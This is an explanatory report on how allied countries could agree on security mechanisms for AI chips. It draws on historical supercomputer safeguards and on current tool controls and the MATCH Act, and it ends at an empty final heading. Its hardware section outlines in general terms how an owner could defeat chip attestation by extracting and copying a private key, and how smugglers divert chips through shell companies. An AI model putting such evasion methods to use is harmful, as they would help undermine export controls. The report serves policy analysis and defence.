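# How the Countries That Make AI Chips Could Agree on Securing Them

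## Who makes an AI chip, and what it means to secure one

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells to data centres. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, using machines, optics and materials from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States. The US government restricts exports of the most powerful chips, above all to China, but smugglers have still moved chips there, apparently in large numbers. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed chips that report their location or reveal tampering. Such features are chip security mechanisms, a term that covers any hardware, firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device), software or inspection procedure that shows where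 a chip is, whether anyone has altered it or how its owner uses it. Because chips are made across several countries, a mechanism required by one government would depend on factories under the authority of others.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell GPUs in the United States but owns no factory that could make them, so its engineers produce a set of design files. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's chips at over 60% of all AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up most of the rest. These are estimates because designers do not consistently disclose their sales, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Most of the figures have a 90% confidence interval about a factor of two wide. The Nvidia estimates are the most certain because the company has disclosed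 some of its shipments. Epoch also tracks AMD and one Chinese designer, Huawei.

The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For Blackwell this is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, puts TSMC's share of the pure-play foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026 and that of its South Korean rival, Samsung Foundry, at 6%. For the previous quarter, Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73%, and a second firm, TrendForce, put it at 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share is much lower under a wider definition of the market that also counts companies manufacturing their own designs. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects it to be 44% in 2026. All these figures include phone processors and many other chips, so they measure TSMC's share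 of AI chip production only indirectly.

TSMC makes chips with machines built by other companies. In the cycle that ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes, one machine deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer, another coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, and a lithography system projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. After the wafer is baked and developed, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material. The cycle repeats for every layer of the chip, and turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

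ASML, which is Dutch, is the only manufacturer of lithography systems that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and advanced chips need these for their finest layers. The smallest feature that a lithography system can print is

k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) expresses how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ stands for refinements of the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best of the older machines. The aperture depends on the optics, which ASML develops with the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. That is Germany's place in the chain, and no second supplier stands behind it at this level.

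TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first among toolmakers by revenue, at $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials (American), Lam Research (American), Tokyo Electron (Japanese) and KLA (American). An investor page, jpstock-reports' *Tokyo Electron* (2026), puts the company's share of the machines that apply and develop photoresist at about 90%. That figure is rough, but if it is close, most factories with EUV machines run them next to equipment that only Tokyo Electron supplies in quantity.

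The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. South Korean companies dominate this market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and that of the American company Micron at 18%. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the balance between the two Korean companies is shifting quickly, though their combined share has, if anything, grown.

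Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC does this too, using a process it calls CoWoS. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its monthly target for CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers. After testing, contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta mount the finished GPUs in servers, which go to data centres directly or through a reseller. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

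Diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to an unauthorised user or country, is probably rarer among those five than among the smaller buyers that resellers supply. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips went first to a data centre in Malaysia, where inspectors could see them, and then to China. Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, so the figure is only an indication.

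### How the export controls work

A company that wants to send a controlled item to a restricted country or customer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS can refuse or attach conditions. It also maintains the Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters check their buyers against. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools, which gives the United States jurisdiction over a GPU shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia even though it never enters the country. The rule broadly has two tests. An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of that technology or software. The other test concerns the destination or the recipient. If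 an item meets both, the foreign seller needs a BIS licence just as an American exporter would. TSMC and Samsung both use American tools, so practically every advanced AI chip made outside China meets the product test.

This gives Washington a veto over sales by other countries' companies, but the veto doesn't let it track the goods after they are sold. CNAS points out that neither exporters nor Commerce officials have a reliable way to know who holds a chip after export. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. Broad controls also give foreign firms a reason to stop using American suppliers, which would remove the basis for US jurisdiction over their products. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress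 without the countries that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment, and that it should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on them.

### Three grades of protection, and a signature

Chip security mechanisms are useful only if the chip's owner cannot defeat them without being detected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, distinguishes several kinds of protection.

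A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it, though it does not prevent the interference. The lid of a jam jar is an example, since its centre pops up once somebody has broken the vacuum. For chips, the equivalent might be a mounting that nobody can take apart and reassemble without leaving marks.

A tamper-responsive device detects interference and reacts. For example, a shop's card reader erases its secret keys if someone opens the casing. An enclosure around an AI chip could contain a fine mesh of wires, or sensors that monitor its electrical resistance and capacitance, and delete the chip's keys when the readings change. This detection requires power, so an attacker could wait until the chip is unpowered in transit. A battery could keep the sensors running. Alternatively, the chip could derive its key from tiny manufacturing variations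 in the enclosure. Drilling a hole, even with the power off, would then change the enclosure and prevent the chip from computing the key.

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-proof" only if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. In practice, this is a claim about how much effort tampering would take. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a burglar with good tools. Most secure hardware is only tamper-resistant, meaning that tampering is too difficult or expensive for some attackers but not others. AI chips are also hard to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through the same walls that keep intruders out. The flexHEG proposal aims for tamper-proof protection, using a secure enclosure with its own monitoring processor.

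Physical protection matters mostly because it protects a secret number. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs.

1. During production the chip generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside a security module on the chip. The manufacturer records the public key.
2. Later a verifier, such as the exporter or a government office, sends the chip a fresh random number.
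3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, adds the random number and signs both with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the recorded public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. The random number rules out a recording of some earlier, honest reply.

The technique is in commercial use. Google remotely verifies that chips in its own data centres have not been compromised, according to CNAS, and the iPhone uses a related mechanism to run only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

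In those cases, though, the owner and the verifier want the same thing. Under an export control, the owner is a possible attacker. An owner who read the private key could copy it to a second device, leave that device in a permitted country to answer all the verifier's questions, and run the original chip anywhere. A copied key would also defeat location checks, in which servers time a chip's signed replies. O'Gara and colleagues add that the instruments for such an attack, including scanning electron microscopes and ion beams that can alter a finished circuit, are becoming cheaper. Nvidia's chips already contain some of the necessary parts, but existing commercial mechanisms mostly assume an attacker without much money or without physical access, so they may not stop an owner who has both.

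### Where each feature would go in

The techniques in the table come mainly from O’Gara and colleagues. Their assignment to production steps is an inference from what each company handles.

| Step | Who does it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Protected key storage, the signing circuit, on-chip tamper sensors |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | A faithful copy of the approved design, with no extra circuits |
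| Packaging | TSMC, with Korean or American memory | Tamper-evident mountings; pairing of processor and memory, so that neither works with a substitute |
| Testing | Foundry or test contractor | Creation of the key pair and registration of the public key |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers | Seals or a tamper-responsive enclosure, backup power |
| Shipment and use | Resellers, data-centre operators | Inspection of seals, remote attestation, location checks, firmware updates |

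Toolmakers do not appear because they never handle an individual chip. They matter indirectly, since control of chipmaking tools limits who could produce advanced chips without the agreed features.

The foundry's row may be the hardest to verify, though it looks the simplest. A signature proves that a reply came from a particular chip running particular firmware, but not that the chip is free of hidden circuits added during design or manufacture. These circuits become harder to find as chips gain layers and their features shrink. Time constrains everything in the upper half of the table, because changes to the silicon could take several years to reach production, and the stock of chips without them grows every quarter. Firmware updates can reach chips already in use, which is why the early proposals rely on them, but they protect less well against an owner with a laboratory.

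### What the allies would have to agree on

As of early December 2026, the United States and its allies have not adopted a joint standard for chip security. To do so, they would have to agree on a specification, how to install it during production, how to check it, and how to respond to violations.

The specification has to start with who the attacker is. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three levels: opponents who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. A tamper-evident seal may be enough to deter a reseller who wants to keep his supplier. It is close to useless against a government that has already decided to break the rules openly, where only a tamper-responsive or stronger design would help. Governments that disagree about whom they are guarding against will therefore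 want different chips. They also have to settle who drafts the specification. CNAS proposes that NIST, the US standards institute, build on existing standards together with industry and international standards bodies, and that the Commerce Department promise to exempt chips with defined security features from future export restrictions. That promise would give Nvidia a commercial reason to comply, but it would do less for a Korean memory maker or a Taiwanese assembler, who would bear some of the cost.

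Where companies are based matters most during installation. The American government can instruct American designers, but the key registration, packaging and enclosure would mostly happen in Taiwan or at Taiwanese companies' plants elsewhere. Someone has to authorise the extra steps, pay for them and decide whether a factory may ship a batch that fails.

Checks take place at the factory and then in the field for years afterwards. Field checks need a register of public keys, and whoever keeps it can learn which chips exist and, with location checks, roughly where they are. Allied governments and their companies may not want the US government alone to keep that register. They would also have to limit what a chip transmits, because data-centre operators will worry about exposing trade secrets and defence ministries about exposing more sensitive information.

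Responses to tampering could range from a letter to the owner or a refusal of further licences to a chip that erases its own keys and stops working. Automatic responses are fast and need no diplomacy, but a sensor fault can also trigger them. If a tamper sensor gives one false alarm per chip every 10,000 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have about ten false alarms a year, each of which would disable a working processor, perhaps in the middle of a training run. Leaving the decision to officials avoids this, but countries would then have to agree whose officials decide when the chip is American, the factory Taiwanese and the data centre in Malaysia.

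## The US–Japan safeguards on supercomputers

The United States and Japan faced many of these questions in the 1980s, when they were the main suppliers of supercomputers, the fastest scientific computers of their day. Governments used them to forecast the weather, break codes and design nuclear weapons. The two countries coordinated their exports and allowed sales to some countries only if the buyer accepted security conditions that continued for years after delivery. The conditions relied mostly on guards, passwords, logbooks and the supplier's own engineers. This was practical for machines that cost millions of dollars each and sold in small numbers, but it would be much harder for AI chips that pass through resellers.

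### An agreement between rivals

American makers such as Cray Research had the supercomputer market largely to themselves until Japanese companies entered it in the early 1980s. After that, a customer who disliked the conditions on a Cray could try a Japanese supplier instead. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study partly funded by the US Commerce Department, describes the accord that followed in 1984. For its first seven years, the two governments coordinated exports of about ten named machines, the fastest available. A new model came under the controls if it exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (the arithmetic used in scientific calculations) per second.

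The Commerce Department published no regulations for the accord and settled the safeguards for each sale informally with the few manufacturers. Manufacturers came to regard its decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japan held its own companies to a looser standard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that the two governments agreed on ground rules for competing over a sale to India in November 1986, and that within weeks American officials were complaining that Japan was not complying.

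By late 1990 several European firms also seemed ready to enter the market, and the accord did not bind them. The United States and Japan renegotiated it between March and June 1991. They replaced the list of names with a published threshold of 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This measure also counts operations other than floating-point arithmetic and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles. Each government got 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) promised consultation before every export to a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expressed hope that European suppliers would cooperate. Both accounts describe a right to be consulted, which is weaker than a veto.

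Goodman and colleagues list five levels of control, which depended on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan applied no controls to each other, and close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal ones. Buyers in a third group, which included South Korea and Sweden, needed a safeguards plan. Those in a fourth group also needed a certificate from their own government, and buyers in countries such as Iran would generally get no supercomputers.

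### What the buyer had to accept

*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 1996), a slightly later US rule, lists the conditions most fully, with 36 in all. The same list later appeared in Supplement No. 3 to *Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations. Officials chose which of these conditions to apply to each licence. The buyer signed a safeguard plan, and the importing country's export-control authority certified the plan and agreed to tell the US government about anything that might undermine it, such as a change of owner.

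The computer had to travel under guard or monitoring and avoid countries that the United States classed as supporters of terrorism. It then had to stay in one secure building, where security staff supervised it round the clock. Connecting it to outside computers required US permission, and placing a terminal outside the building generally did too. The security staff issued passwords, changed them at unpredictable intervals and could refuse them to anyone. Nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use the machine without US permission.

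The safeguards also covered the programs that users ran. The machine had two modes. In development mode, users could write and test programs, which the security staff could inspect. Before a program could use the machine's full resources in production mode, the security staff and the supplier's representatives had to certify that it served an approved purpose. Software then protected the program against changes, and the operating system recorded a statistical profile of each run.

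Suppliers' representatives worked on site or stayed within easy reach, guided the security staff and were present when new accounts were opened. Only they could see the operating system's source code or maintain the machine, and they kept the stock of spare parts to a minimum. The small stock gave the exporting country leverage over the buyer after delivery, because a violation could end the supply of parts.

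Security staff checked the usage logs daily and sent monthly reports. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, carried out a quarterly audit. American officials or the exporter could also inspect the site at short notice at least once a year, examining users' programs and data as well as the hardware. The Commerce Department estimated that the paperwork would take five minutes for each log and thirty for each monthly report, not counting the work of the guards, engineers and auditor.

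Even this list had gaps, including remote access. When Cray wanted to sell a machine to Israeli universities, it argued that a bomb designer would not risk exposing his data on an open network. An American official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Wisconsin Project campaigned against such exports, but the official's worry was reasonable, since guards at the site can't see who is logging in from another campus.

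Congress later required inspection visits for powerful computers sent to countries such as China and India, even when the exporter had not needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, points out that these visits could reveal that a computer was missing but did not verify how it was being used. Commerce Department officials had not visited any of the machines that went to China before the US and China reached an arrangement in June 1998, and thought it futile to try. The distinction between a machine's location and its use also matters for current inspections of AI chips.

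### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The United States worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or help India design nuclear weapons. Talks stalled for a year. American negotiators had reportedly wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India saw as infringing its sovereignty. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by December 1986 the Americans were widely believed to have dropped both demands. India had meanwhile shown interest in a Japanese model, which made the ground rules between Washington and Tokyo important.

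The United States and India signed the agreement in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, which cost $20 million. A minister told the Indian parliament that the two models used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). The United States had therefore limited the amount of computing power India received, but not the type of technology. India's national weather centre, NCMRWF, put the machine into service in March 1989.

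*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer was under direct US security until 1994. This seems at odds with the reported concession on American operators, though guarding a computer is different from operating it, and the terms may have become stricter before the signing. The restrictions had some effect. Stuart Auerbach, in a 1993 article reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian press report that the centre turned away engineers with urgent calculations to make for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. In a 1987 letter held by the National Security Archive (1987), Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had named both that aircraft and the supercomputer as symbols of cooperation with the United States.

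Cray's officials cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked. It is good evidence that they stopped people who asked openly, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an authorised user from running something else under an approved project's name.

A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. Cray built the $10 million machine, but American officials argued about the safeguards for two years, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent about the same amount developing its own computer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray and cost $350,000. The Param's buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

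Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought that forcing India to build its own machine, the Param, vindicated the policy, but Cray's director of international trade said that the US government had created a competitor. Milhollin has a point, because having to build its own machine delayed India, and a machine made of many small parts may be less useful in practice than its theoretical speed suggests. But safeguards cover only imported machines, so India could use the Param in its nuclear programme with no logs, guards or inspections.

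### Setting the threshold, and raising it

| Date | What counted as a controlled supercomputer |
|---|---|
| 1984–1991 | About ten named machines, plus new ones above 100 Mflops |
| June 1991 | Machines above 195 Mtops |
| December 1993 | Machines above 1,500 Mtops; the US government had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 (US rule) | For India, China and Russia: above 2,000 Mtops for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for anyone. For South Korea and others: above 10,000 |

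Goodman and colleagues tried to put the choice of number on a firmer basis. In their framework a threshold T is workable only while

L ≤ T ≤ U,

where L is the most powerful kind of computer whose spread governments can no longer stop, and U is the computing power needed for the least demanding important military task that lies above L. A threshold below L is unenforceable. One above U lets through the computers that the policy exists to withhold.

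L depends on how small the machines are, how many exist, how many companies make and sell them, and how easily an owner can expand one. The study put L at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops for mid-1995. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of operational tasks, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The gap between L and these tasks was usable but shrinking. The study expected L to reach 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the starting point of both groups.

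Ordinary microprocessors were responsible for most of this rise. Manufacturers were putting several of them into one workstation, fast links could join workstations, and better software could divide a difficult problem among them. The 1996 rule cites all three developments. Its general licences did not cover parts that an exporter knew would push a computer over the limit, but buyers with such plans had little reason to disclose them. The Stanford study barely covered clusters of separate computers, so its estimates of L were, if anything, too low.

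GAO was not convinced by the case for the 1996 change. *Export Controls*, its 1998 testimony, found that countries such as China and India could not obtain computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restriction, and that American companies reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. This weakens the argument that other countries would have sold the computers if the United States had not. It weakens the Stanford argument less, because that argument was about how easily any supplier's computers could be diverted. A later GAO report concluded that the control system could not prevent countries of concern from obtaining high-performance computing.

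The agreement with Japan did not slow the loosening of export controls. Washington pressed for looser controls, and the State Department proposed ending the agreement unless Japan relaxed its controls too, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*. The two governments then renegotiated the agreement, drawing largely on the Stanford study. Each time the threshold rose, computers below the new line lost their safeguards. American reviewers had voted against the sale of one computer to a closed Israeli military site because nobody could check on it there. Once the threshold rose to 7,000 Mtops, the sale no longer needed a security plan and could go ahead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

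In a later policy statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips above 2,000 Mtops to be on sale by late 1999 or early 2000. By January 2001 the president was on his sixth revision of the computer controls, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The general control level later reached 190,000 Mtops, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure. In 2006 the Commerce Department adopted a new performance formula and removed the section of its regulations on high-performance computers. It kept a shorter version of the bureau's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, and the current Export Administration Regulations still contain a safeguard-plan requirement, although the allied agreement around it lost most of its force.

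### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The supercomputer accord operated alongside a wider system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies founded in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Eastern Bloc. Exceptions to its embargo required unanimity, so any member could block another's sale. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which countries of concern covertly acquired and used Western high-performance computers during the Cold War. CoCom members shared an adversary and, for most of that period, controlled nearly all the supply of these computers.

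CoCom ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Wassenaar members exchange information and agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. To prepare for the information exchange, the US government told exporters in its 1996 rule to expect to report every six months on sales of computers of 2,000 Mtops or more to certain destinations. Members had approved one another's sensitive exports in advance under CoCom, but under Wassenaar they would at most hear about them afterwards.

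Wassenaar's membership is also a poor fit for AI chips. Russia is a member and can block any new entry, because the lists change only by consensus. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member. It can copy the lists into its own law, but it has no vote on them and isn't bound by them. These problems help to explain the interest in a new regime modeled on CoCom.

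## Controls on chipmaking tools, from the 2023 deal to the MATCH Act

In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on controlling the machines that make chips. It is the closest thing to a joint allied control on advanced chips since CoCom ended. The three governments never published it, and each wrote its own rules, so ASML faces different limits on what it may sell or repair in China than its American competitors do. The US Congress is now close to passing the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to remove those differences and extend American controls to their companies if they miss it.

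### What the three governments agreed

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why the United States acted alone at first. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Acting alone risked "backfilling", in which Dutch or Japanese companies develop substitutes for the American machines and sell them to a Chinese market that American companies have had to leave. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

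The American rules sorted equipment into two groups. Eleven types of machine are useful only for advanced chips, and a Chinese-owned plant could expect the US to refuse a licence for any of them. For machines that can make both old and new chips, the exporter needed a licence only if the plant produced logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above similar thresholds. SMIC, China's leading foundry, could therefore still buy these machines for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones.

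People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to prevent backfilling and to restrict advanced lithography. CSIS inferred most of the other terms before either government had published its rules. It expected the restrictions to begin at immersion lithography, the generation just before EUV, which uses a film of water between lens and wafer to raise the numerical aperture. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019.

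Immersion machines were a harder case legally because the Wassenaar lists did not cover them. A lithography system is on the list if its wavelength is shorter than 193 nanometres or if its smallest printable feature is 45 nanometres or less. The list calculates that feature with the formula k₁ × λ / NA and sets k₁ at 0.35. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 this gives

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres,

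which is just outside the limit. The calculation ignores multiple patterning, a technique in which a factory exposes the same layer several times to produce finer features than one exposure allows. Russia had made clear that it would veto changes to the list, so the Dutch had to find a legal basis elsewhere.

### Two national laws and the gaps between them

The EU regulation on dual-use exports gives member states some freedom to control goods that are not on the common list. The Dutch used its Article 9, which allows national controls for reasons of public security, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. CSIS had earlier expected them to use Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch regulation of June 2023, made under Article 9, required licences for some previously uncontrolled chipmaking equipment. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade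 act to require licences for 23 types of equipment.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023 but did not enforce their rules until July and September, respectively. Chinese buyers used the delay to import more chipmaking equipment. China's imports in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, mostly from those two countries, according to customs data reported by the Financial Times and cited by CSIS.

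| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| New advanced machines | Licence needed; officials normally refuse Chinese-owned plants | Licence needed for listed machines; Japan reportedly does not presume refusal |
| Ordinary machines for an advanced plant | Restricted because of what the plant makes | Free unless the machine itself is on a list |
| Servicing | American companies may not support advanced Chinese plants | ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines there |
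| Parts | Restricted along with the machines, and also for Chinese toolmakers | Only listed parts; no special control on supplying Chinese toolmakers |

The most important gap in the controls is probably servicing. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers who work full-time inside Chinese plants, calibrating machines and swapping parts. Some of these plants are known to make advanced chips, and some of the machines are ones the two companies could no longer sell there. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials have to stay away. Chinese chipmakers depend on this servicing, which gives the allies the kind of leverage the United States once had through Cray's engineers and spare parts, but the allies have mostly not used it.

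### What the allies' laws allow

The later CSIS study, written in early 2025, examines whether allies could close these gaps if they wanted to. It compares their powers with four American ones: listing a product, naming a buyer, restricting a use, and restricting the services that citizens and companies provide. The table summarises all but the restrictions on use. Allied rules on uses mostly cover only weapons of mass destruction and military purposes, whereas American rules also cover the production of advanced chips.

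| | Listing tools without a multilateral agreement | Naming Chinese buyers | Restricting services |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Cannot require it; members act individually | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 | Only through sanctions | As for the EU |
| Germany | Yes, under Article 9 | Only through sanctions | As for the EU |
| Japan | Yes, under its foreign trade act | Yes, but only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only |
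| South Korea | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | As for Japan, though a separate law protects industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes, including some controls on China as a whole | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | As for Japan, though other rules restrict help to China's chip industry |

CSIS found no ally that had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies under controls like the American Entity List. Taiwan has since moved in that direction, adding Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025.

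None of the six has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company may be able to avoid their export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three groups of chemicals used in electronics manufacturing. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the controls. A toolmaker could in principle do the same with a controlled machine, although moving production would be far harder for a lithography system than for a chemical.

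The study still attributes much of the difference to willingness. The Netherlands and Japan needed no new statutes for their 2023 controls, so they could have acted earlier or gone further with the powers they had. Servicing is a partial exception. The United States treats help with advanced chip production as possible support for weapons of mass destruction, so an existing power covers it. The allies have similar powers but don't interpret them that way.

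### The MATCH Act, step by step

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill named five Chinese companies and gave allies 150 days to match American controls. It would have barred immersion lithography systems and cryogenic etching tools from all of China, but an amendment soon dropped the etching tools.

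Baumgartner then rewrote the bill for the committee to consider on 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The June version would work as follows.

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments, together with the Defense and Energy Departments, identify "chokepoint" equipment. This means tools and components that no country of concern makes in high volume at comparable quality. They also identify the plants in those countries that make advanced chips. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State can add others.
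2. American diplomats immediately ask the allied supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls, and the departments report to Congress on the talks by day 120.
3. By day 240 the departments either certify that every allied supplier has adopted the controls or send Congress a list of those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps.
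4. If there is no certificate, Commerce must apply US controls to tools exported from the countries on the list. Officials would normally refuse licences for chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China, exporters could send nothing within US jurisdiction to an advanced plant, and servicing there would need a licence.
5. Once an ally adopts the controls, the departments may lift the American ones. If the ally later weakens its rules, or starts granting licences too freely, the departments must reimpose the US controls within 60 days.

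The law would expire after five years. It would exempt existing plants in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, which matters to Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with factories there.

Under the bill, the American claim to jurisdiction in step 4 would cover any foreign machine that contains any controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology or equipment. A December 2024 rule already uses a similar test, which CSIS says treats effectively every chip in the world as American. That rule exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan, but the bill would allow Commerce to remove such exemptions.

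The Senate version is quicker and would give allies 150 days, with a conditional extension of up to 90 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). It is also slightly more conciliatory, putting more weight on positive incentives for allies, according to ChinaTalk.

Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House opposed the MATCH Act, while three conservative groups urged House leaders to include it in the defence bill. By November, members of both parties were criticising how the administration had policed chip sales to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 3 December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence package, along with two bills on chips themselves, including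 the Chip Security Act. The negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress had not passed the package, but the MATCH Act was likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the president signs it in late December, a 150-day period would end in late May 2027 and a 240-day period in late August.

According to Eastland's sources, earlier provisions would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines, but a late concession in the final version lets them do so with US permission. The Senate version already used licences, but with a policy of denying them, and the House texts also seem to apply a presumption of denial to servicing. If the final text keeps that presumption, the concession will change little in practice, whereas case-by-case review would leave room for repairs at plants that make older chips.

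### What the Netherlands and Japan stand to lose

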